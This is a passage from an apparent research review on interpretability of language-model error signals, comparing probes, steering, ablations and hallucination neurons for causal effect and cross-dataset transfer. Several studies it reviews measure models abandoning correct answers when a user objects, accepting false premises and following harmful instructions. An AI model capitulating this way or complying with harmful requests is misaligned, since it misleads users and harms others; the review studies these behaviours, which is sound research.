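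Tiwari and colleagues then ablated different groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Ablating 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27 per cent. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't caused by garbled output. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared ones.

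None of this made the model more truthful. On a set of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true.

Ablating the entire direction t_G changed 18 per cent of answers, so the probe as a whole is not a mere correlate. A direction can therefore pass a causal test even when some of the features it reads have little influence. Alignment was also a crude way to find the influential features. Tiwari and colleagues then took into account how active each feature was and identified the 16 that contributed most to the probe's score. Ablating these also changed 18 per cent of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the 16 best-aligned features.

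If the third view is right, a detector that uses only the shared features should generalize better to new data than one that uses the probe-only features. Tiwari and colleagues distinguished prediction from influence, but they didn't test either group of features on another task, so their experiment doesn't show which group generalizes better.

### Errors that steering doesn't correct

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to correct errors. They tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer, at three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became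 correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues computed their direction as a difference of averages, so the weakness that Sadeghi and Becker found in probe directions can't explain the failure. But the signal was weak, as the probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73, and in the two largest models they scored 0.10 and 0.08 below output confidence. Success was also hard to achieve, because steering can't make a model produce a fact it never stored. Roy and colleagues accept that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that steering at one layer and position may have been the wrong intervention.

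Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest that steering may more easily change whether a model answers than what it answers. They pushed three models towards "unknown" on questions from PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the share that became refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. Some other errors were on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected 3 to 11 per cent of these, about as many as a random push did.

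Other researchers also report signals that they could read but not use for correction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a modest error signal in answers to medical questions, but steering along it didn't correct them. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a direction predicted hallucinations with about 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed it, later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps and the model still hallucinated. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used a probe that detects a corrupted value in an earlier step of a problem. Removing the value cut the share of cases the probe flagged from 96–100 per cent to 32–39 per cent, without a matching gain in accuracy.

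These results show that a signal can predict errors even when intervening on it doesn't correct them. They don't show that a signal can be general without influencing the model, because a failure to correct errors on one dataset doesn't measure how well the detector works on others.

### Which studies measured both properties

Few of these experiments tested the same signal for both causal effect and transfer:

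| Study | Causal effect | Transfer | Same signal in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Yes | Yes, to other true and false statements | Yes |
| Cho and colleagues | Yes, on TruthfulQA | Yes, to other question collections | Nearly; the transfer probe read a five-dimensional summary of the activations |
| *Causality ≠ Invariance* | Yes | Yes, to other prompt formats | Yes, but for word relations |
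| Ying and colleagues | Yes, in an 8-billion-parameter model | Yes, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter model | No |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Yes | Only between models | No; they compared a probe with a difference of averages |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Yes | No | – |
| Roy and colleagues | Yes, with no corrections | No | – |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | No | Yes | – |

For truth signals, the evidence that causal influence and generality are separate comes mainly from Marks and Tegmark, with support from Cho and colleagues. Their results are good evidence that a strong steering effect doesn't guarantee transfer. The evidence that a signal can be general without influencing the output is weaker, because the best candidate, Ying and colleagues' general direction, did affect the output.

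Huang and colleagues found that causal variables predicted errors better on changed prompts, which may still be compatible with this view. Marks and Tegmark's probes all read activations that an intervention had already shown to matter, and differed only in direction. Huang and colleagues' probes gained mainly where the causal variable wasn't at the last token. Interventions may therefore be more useful for finding where to read a signal than for choosing a direction there. The Qwen3-Coder experiment is a partial exception, because its causal subspace did somewhat better than the full hidden state that contained it.

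## What an intervention test can show

The four views disagree partly because researchers call a signal "causal" after tests of very different strength. The tests range from Chen and colleagues' estimates, which involved no intervention, to Cho and colleagues' steering experiment, which changed the error rate. Whether causal signals transfer better depends on which of these results counts as causal.

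### What a positive result needs

A steering experiment needs a random push of the same size as a control, because random pushes can have sizeable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers the model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At two of the six strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. At the higher of these two strengths, the probe's direction moved the rate 34 points up or 25 points down relative to the random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between Chinese and English, reports that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English.

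The same distance can disturb a model more in one direction than in another, so equal length isn't a complete control. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore uses three controls: a random direction of equal length, a direction derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a push matched to the real one by how much it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the effects of all three controls stayed close to zero.

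The output must also stay coherent, or a side effect may look like success, as may have happened with the repetitive summaries in O'Neill and colleagues' study. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) checks this for a direction that makes Gemma-2-9B use analogies. Adding the direction raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, and the text remained fluent. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to both raise and lower the score.

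Testing pushes of several strengths helps for a similar reason. If the model uses a signal, the effect should usually grow with the strength of the push until the output breaks down. An effect that appears at only one of many strengths may be chance. Cho and colleagues tried 20 strengths, up to a quarter of the average length of the activations.

An intervention test of an error signal has to measure correctness, not a preference for one answer word. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that steering raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 on 504 trials in which the secret bit was 1, but a push towards the answer "1" would have the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, one truth direction changed the results at nine doses, and at all nine the model became more truthful for one value of the bit and less truthful for the other. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations likewise mostly turned "True"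 into "False". Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer would reveal such a bias.

The effect should also appear on data not used to find the direction or choose the layer and dose, because these choices can overfit the examples used to make them. Cho and colleagues tested their direction on new questions, but they measured correctness crudely, by comparing the words of each response with lists of right and wrong answers.

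### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can meet all these conditions and still cause something that never happens when the model runs on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a common risk. Suppose a model's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 in two dimensions. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Pasting the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Both coordinates are normal values, but no real input produces them together.

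Grant and colleagues tested three common methods: shifting activations by a difference of averages, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search, which Huang and colleagues used to find their causal variables. All three moved activations measurably away from their normal distribution. This is harmless if the displacement doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers computations that never occur on ordinary inputs. In that case, the experiment shows a way to make the model produce an answer, but not how the model normally produces it.

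### Acting through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0.

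Suppose the base input is 1, with h = (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with h = (5, 0, 5). An interchange intervention along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the input. But in a normal run, neither of the two units in that direction contributes to the output. The intervention activates the dormant second unit because the ignored first unit differs between the two inputs.

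Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of giving the name that occurs only once in a sentence. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to this task, but using distributed alignment search, they found a direction there that seemed to carry the position of the name. The table compares this direction with one in the residual stream. It gives the percentage by which each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100 per cent mean that the preference reversed on average.

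| What they replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the relevant later weights ignore. If the model uses the direction, removing this part should make little difference, and replacing all the activations should also work. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, but the MLP direction failed both. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem because all information from earlier layers passes through it at a given token.

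In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the check can rule out correct explanations. In the three-unit network, even the direction (0, 0, 1), which does carry the signal, has a disconnected part. When they removed that part, the intervention gave 1.8 instead of 5. But the removal also shortens the direction, and if the direction is rescaled to length 1, the intervention gives 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, so this small network can't settle the dispute.

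Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They report interchange intervention accuracies of about 85 per cent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

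High accuracy doesn't guarantee that an intervention works through the model's normal mechanism either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They tested distributed alignment search on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", using models with the more easily detectable pathways. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the successful interventions relied mainly on the planted pathways.

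On the same task, two measures of distance from normal activations failed to identify the misleading interventions (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), because these tended to stay closer to normal activations than the sound ones did. Liu and Chen instead restrict later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

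Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the search had to avoid the subspace with the genuine signal.

### Why a signal may seem to have no effect

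A null result can be just as misleading. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or token position, or made too small a change. Other copies of the information may remain, or normally inactive backup components may take over. The direction may also be a poor estimate of the one the model uses. Several of these problems could still explain why Roy and colleagues failed to correct any errors.

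Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to rule out more of them. They corrupted one step in a chain of reasoning by Gemma-2-9B and let the model continue. Sometimes it ignored or corrected the false step, and sometimes it followed the step to a wrong answer. Linear probes predicted which cases would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Jia and Mu then steered along a probe's direction in four experiments:

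| Question | Design | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dose matter? | 11 strengths from −10 to +10, 198 examples | 4,356 |
| Does the layer matter? | 9 layers, 3 strengths, 100 examples | 5,400 |
| Does the direction matter? | 4 random directions, 3 strengths, 50 examples | 1,200 |
| Does the dataset matter? | 2 datasets, 3 strengths, about 100 examples each | 600 |

When the model had followed the false step, its error rate stayed between 88 and 97 per cent at every steering dose, with no trend. When it had ignored the step, steering caused no errors in 726 trials. Steering in random directions gave similar results.

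Steering appeared to have a strong effect in an early summary, with the error rate rising from 5.3 to as much as 30.3 per cent, because the summary pooled groups of examples with very different error rates. Three equal groups with error rates of 0, 0 and 94 per cent average about 31 per cent even if steering has no effect, so a change in the mix of examples can look like an effect of the steering dose.

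This null result is better supported than most, but it has gaps. In most of the layer experiment's examples, the model had ignored the false step, so the experiment shows that steering at other layers didn't cause errors, but not whether it could have corrected them. When Jia and Mu steered with eight probe directions together, 14 of 57 error-following cases (25 per cent) changed at the strongest setting, compared with at most 5 per cent for a single direction. This was the best result among 66 combinations of directions and doses, so it probably overstates the effect. Even so, the original null result applied only to one direction, not to everything the probes could read.

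### A capitulation direction in eight models

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models questions from TriviaQA and then had a user object to the answer. To find the direction, they took each question on which a model sometimes kept its correct answer and sometimes switched to a wrong one, and subtracted the average activation when it kept the answer from the average when it switched. Comparing cases within a question prevents the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

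Under criteria set before data collection, a direction was usable if its AUROC reached 0.70 and exceeded the range expected from shuffled labels. No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction. The study then ablated the direction at every layer in three models and measured answer flips on held-out questions, meaning the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in answer flips (percentage points) | 95% interval |
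|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the strongest direction had a detectable effect, reducing flips from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts its causal relevance. The weakest direction also predicted flips better than shuffled labels did, so a probe can be statistically significant without having a detectable causal effect.

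Three directions in three models are little evidence for a general rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction might be as influential as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes a reduction that large, but 13 per cent of its responses were repetitive loops, both with and without the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed its ablation to limit costs.

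The positive result has weaknesses too. Aamir and Bin Adil don't report ablating a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B, and their negative control was the failed direction in a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also tested the ablation only on answers that were correct at first, so the model could have flipped less often because it had become less likely to change any answer, even in response to a valid correction. They leave testing on a second kind of task to future work, so the result doesn't yet show whether the more influential direction also transfers better.

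### A state that seems readable but not steerable

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the same probes for both influence and transfer, though on a signal unrelated to errors. They told the models to explain each answer either to a PhD researcher or to a five-year-old. A probe for this "audience expertise" was 83 per cent accurate in Qwen3-14B and 99 per cent in Qwen3-30B. Steering along the probe's direction hardly changed a score for technical language (by −0.05 and −0.04). Yet probes trained on exam questions from MMLU-Pro were 100 per cent accurate on SimpleQA in both models.

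This looks like the missing example for the fourth view, a general signal that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues call the state "read-only", but the steering test was too weak to establish that. It used one small steering strength in each direction and 16 mathematics problems, which leave little room for technical vocabulary. Changing the instruction moved the two models' language scores by 2.00 and 1.82 on other questions, so both models respond to information about the audience. In the much larger Qwen3-235B, steering moved the score by −0.50, a clear change but in the wrong direction.

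The transfer test was also easier than the change of dataset suggests, because the SimpleQA prompts contained the same kinds of instructions as the training prompts and a probe could succeed by recognising their wording. The study's positive results also come from small samples. Steering another state, the model's assessment of its own ability, raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 25 to 44 per cent, or from 4 to 7 correct answers out of 16.

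### A scale of causal evidence

The scale below combines these conditions. Each level also requires everything in the levels before it.

| Level | What researchers have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Predicts only | The signal separates right answers from wrong ones | Azizian and colleagues' probes |
| 1. Changes the output | Altering the signal changes the output, but general disturbance could explain the change | O'Neill and colleagues' hallucination direction |
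| 2. Has a specific effect | The output changes as expected, stays coherent and changes more than under equally large controls | Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown entity" direction, which affects refusals |
| 3. Changes correctness | Errors become rarer or more common, and a bias towards one answer can't explain it | Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA direction |
| 4. Mediates correctness on held-out data | The effect recurs on new questions, and further checks show that the model uses the signal in ordinary runs | None of these; Cho and colleagues used held-out questions but didn't report a check for dormant paths |

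Huang and colleagues' interchange interventions provide a different part of the evidence for level 4. They show that the model uses a variable, but because they start from correct answers, they don't show that restoring the variable would correct an error.

A level, like any causal validation, applies only to what the researchers tested. If they steer at one layer and read errors at another, the detector remains at level 0. Intervening on the capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-7B changed errors on held-out questions, but the direction stays at level 1 until a random ablation in the same model rules out general disturbance as the cause.

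Even a level 4 signal may not transfer to a new dataset. To test the third view, researchers would need to compare signals at different levels on the same new task, and intervene to check that the model still uses the higher-level signal there.

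## Hallucination neurons, a signal put to both tests

Most error signals have been studied by a single research group, but several groups have tested hallucination neurons for both prediction and causal effect. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict its hallucinations. Changing the activity of these neurons also changed the model's behaviour. Later studies got conflicting results on how well the neurons predict errors in other settings and on what they do.

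### The contribution score

Each neuron in an MLP has an activation, which is a single number, and an output vector, which is fixed after training. The MLP multiplies each output vector by the neuron's activation and adds up the results:

MLP output = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where z is a neuron's activation and w is its output vector. Gao and colleagues measured the contribution of neuron j as

score = |zⱼ| × |wⱼ| / |MLP output|

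where the bars around a vector stand for its length. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.1, and another has an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2. They add vectors of length 0.4 and 2. If the whole MLP output has a length of 10, their scores are 0.04 and 0.20, so the less active neuron contributes five times as much.

Gao and colleagues call the score a measure of "causal efficacy", but computing it involves no intervention. The score does not account for the direction of the neuron's vector or what later layers do with it, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both have high scores.

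### Selecting the neurons

To find neurons that predict hallucinations, Gao and colleagues used TriviaQA questions:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.
2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over these tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.
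3. They trained a sparse linear classifier to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses. This discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active during any answer.
4. They kept the neurons with positive weights, which are those whose contribution rises when the answer is wrong.

This left 0.01 to 0.35 neurons per thousand, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly nine of about 459,000 MLP neurons.

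### Accuracy on new questions

The researchers then tested the classifiers on single answers to new questions from TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (NQ), on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and on questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a fictional medicine. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the accuracy of classifiers that use the same number of random neurons.

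| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
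| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On average, accuracy fell from 79 per cent on TriviaQA to 69 per cent on NQ and 71 per cent on BioASQ, but it stayed more than ten points above the accuracy of random neurons. The shift between datasets is fairly small, since all three consist of factual questions with short answers in the model's own words. Gao and colleagues compared the classifiers only with random neurons, so their results don't show whether the selected neurons predict errors better than output confidence does.

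Results on questions about invented things varied much more. In Llama-3.1-8B the classifier did worse than guessing, although Gao and colleagues describe its advantage over random neurons as consistent across all models and settings. A high score is also hard to interpret. The right response to a question about an invented medicine is to say that it is unknown, so the classifier may only be separating answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, a classifier using random neurons did this with 81 per cent accuracy.

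Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the base versions of the instruction-tuned models. Their AUROC was above chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ and BioASQ, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, instruction tuning had changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of the average neuron, which may be why the classifiers still worked.

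### Scaling changes compliance

For the causal test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3. At 0 the neurons are switched off, at 1 nothing changes, and at 3 their activations triple. The researchers suspected that models hallucinate because they are too eager to satisfy a request, so they measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
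- adopting false information supplied in the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with α, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for example, first became more likely to give in to an objecting user as α increased, and then less likely.

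The neurons were chosen to predict wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, but these tests don't measure how often the model gives such answers. A model that describes a cat's feathers is making things up, but it could do this more or less often without any change in its TriviaQA score. Gao and colleagues used accuracy on TriviaQA, with the neurons switched off, to help decide how many neurons to select. But their scaling results concern only compliance, and they report no control in which they scaled random neurons.

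Hugo Nguyen ran that control in an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B, which found 38 neurons and an accuracy of 76.5 per cent. Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that scaling these neurons raised the share of answers that followed false information in the prompt by 2.09 percentage points per unit of α, while scaling random sets of 38 neurons raised it by 0.02 points. The effect is therefore specific to the selected neurons but narrow, because the result was the same at every value of α for 862 of the 1,000 questions.

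The result for harmful instructions didn't hold up as well. In an earlier report, *Week 2*, Nguyen notes that Gao and colleagues cut off responses after 256 tokens, when a model may still be giving a disclaimer before it complies. With the same limit, Nguyen found that harmful responses rose by 6.2 points between α = 0 and α = 3. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, they rose by 3.0 points, and the 95 per cent interval, from −1.2 to 7.2, included zero. Nguyen hadn't yet tested whether scaling affected factual accuracy.

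### Transfer between six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested much larger shifts. They selected neurons separately in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tried each classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. These are the averages for the five models:

| Trained on (answer format) | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
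|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
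| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but the domains they compare also differ in task. For general knowledge, the model answers TriviaQA questions in its own words. For finance, it labels the sentiment of a sentence, and for code, it says whether a program has a security flaw, so an error in either of these last two tasks is a wrong classification rather than an invented fact.

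Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these are the only two multiple-choice tasks. A shared format isn't always enough, since morality and code both have two possible labels and transfer between them was close to chance. But the code classifiers were weak even on code.

Some classifiers did worse than chance in a new domain. On moral judgements, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 in Nemotron-4B, and the one trained on law had an AUROC of 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which signal an error in one domain signal a correct answer in another. If so, the relation depends on the model, because the classifier trained on law had an AUROC of 0.779 on moral judgements in Nemotron-4B. The test sets were small, with 66 moral questions for Nemotron-4B and 26 for Llama-3.1-8B.

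A classifier could also produce such reversals by detecting which label the model output. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often when asked whether programs are faulty, so most of its errors are "yes" answers. Neurons that track "yes" would then predict errors. In a second task where the model answers "no" too often, the same neurons would predict correct answers. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report a test that would rule this out.

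They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before answering. The average AUROC within a domain rose slightly, to 0.806, but the changes varied widely. On general knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 in Mistral-7B and fell from 0.805 to 0.698 in Llama-3.1-8B. In six of the 30 combinations of model and domain, the model gave the same responses under both prompts, so only the other 24 test the effect of changing the prompt.

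The number of selected neurons changed too, from 131 to 55 in one case and from 71 to 171 in another. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning moves the signal to other neurons. Part of the change may come from the selection method, which selected somewhat different neurons each time it ran on the same data. Response length may also contribute. When Nguyen averaged the scores over whole responses, 36 of the 38 neurons tracked length more strongly than truth.

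### Unstable selection and shared signals

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined the selection method directly in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. In Gemma, nine neurons predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811, eight did so on BioASQ with 0.974, and four on NQ with 0.628. The prediction result replicated, though prediction was weak on NQ.

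The identity of the neurons was much less certain. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. As with Azizian and colleagues' sparse probes, the classifier may have kept only one of several similar neurons, and small differences in the data can decide which one. Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on random resamples of the training data and compared the results by Jaccard similarity:

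J(A, B) = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

The average similarity was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ. At a similarity of 0.47, two sets of ten neurons share about six. A different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of choosing among them, ranked few of the same neurons highly (10 per cent for TriviaQA, 25 per cent for BioASQ and none for NQ).

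The number of selected neurons also depends partly on the chosen penalty strength. In Nguyen's replication, a weaker penalty increased the number from 38 to 219 and raised accuracy from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent.

Cavus and colleagues also tested transfer in Gemma. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The last column shows how many neurons the classifiers for the two datasets shared. Some of these counts come from separate runs of the same procedure.

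| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 0.781 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | NQ | 0.721 | 0.653 | 1 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.502 | 4 |
| BioASQ | NQ | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0 |
| NQ | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.622 | 1 |
| NQ | BioASQ | 0.809 | 0.540 | 0 |

Four shared neurons out of 348,160 are far more than chance would produce. But the NQ and BioASQ classifiers shared none, and the NQ classifier still reached 0.809 on BioASQ. Different neurons can evidently carry the same signal, so Vaddi and Vaddi's failed transfers don't establish that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. The BioASQ classifier could still rank answers on the other datasets better than chance, but its balanced accuracies were low because its old threshold for flagging answers no longer worked.

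Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found further evidence that the signal is widely distributed. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on medical questions. In BioMistral-7B, a probe on 500 random neurons from one layer had an AUROC of 0.807, almost the same as their best probe's 0.808. Choosing the neurons that individually best predicted errors helped mainly when the probe was limited to fewer than about 50 neurons.

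### Effects on factual errors

If the selected neurons cause hallucinations, switching them off should reduce wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on 200 new questions per domain in three models. Switching off each domain's own neurons raised its hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and random neurons also had almost no effect.

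Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect, on 500 questions with five random seeds. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But switching them off made the models less accurate, by 2.4 points on TriviaQA, whereas removing a cause of error should make them more accurate. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy.

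Switching off random neurons also produced much of the drop on TriviaQA. It lowered the score by 1.4 points, leaving only 1.0 point specific to the selected neurons. On BioASQ, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from switching off the selected ones. The reported significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with leaving the model unmodified, so it doesn't show that they matter more than random ones. Cavus and colleagues also didn't check whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities.

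The drop in accuracy could be consistent with Gao and colleagues' results. If the neurons make a model more willing to answer, switching them off might turn both wrong and right answers into refusals. Accuracy would then fall even though the model made fewer false claims. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so distinguishing this from an increase in false answers would require separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

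Vankadaru and colleagues were no more successful at correcting errors. They compared steering selected neurons with controls in 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, and found no significant differences in correctness after correcting for multiple tests. In some combinations, however, the test data contained fewer than 50 hallucinations, too few to detect a modest effect.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, a study of invented references. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list papers on computer science topics, then looked for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a reference. Switching off the neurons that predicted title errors raised title accuracy from 76.3 to 82.8 per cent, and switching off those that predicted author errors raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent. Switching off random neurons lowered both.

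These gains may be evidence of a causal signal that isn't general. Each probe trained on the model's hidden states worked well on its own field of the reference (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but was close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). The probes and the intervention used different signals, though, and the gains weren't consistent. Switching off the neurons for venues lowered venue accuracy by 6.1 points, and the neurons for years and DOIs had little effect on their own fields. Each condition covered about 100 references, so a gain of six points means about six more correct entries.

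### Why the results conflict

The three main studies differ in several ways that matter:

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Six domains in several formats | Short factual questions |
| Training labels | Right or wrong ten times out of ten, without refusals | One answer per question | Right ten times or never, with refusals counted as wrong |
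| Neuron score | Divided by the size of the MLP output | Not divided | Divided by the size of the MLP output |
| Outcome of scaling | Compliance | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |

The size of the shift probably explains most of the disagreement about transfer. Average AUROC fell by 0.10 between Cavus and colleagues' three datasets, which share a format, and by 0.22 between Vaddi and Vaddi's domains. A change of subject alone needn't do much harm, since the TriviaQA classifier did better on biomedical questions than on trivia. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, the subject, the format and what counted as an error all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the failures.

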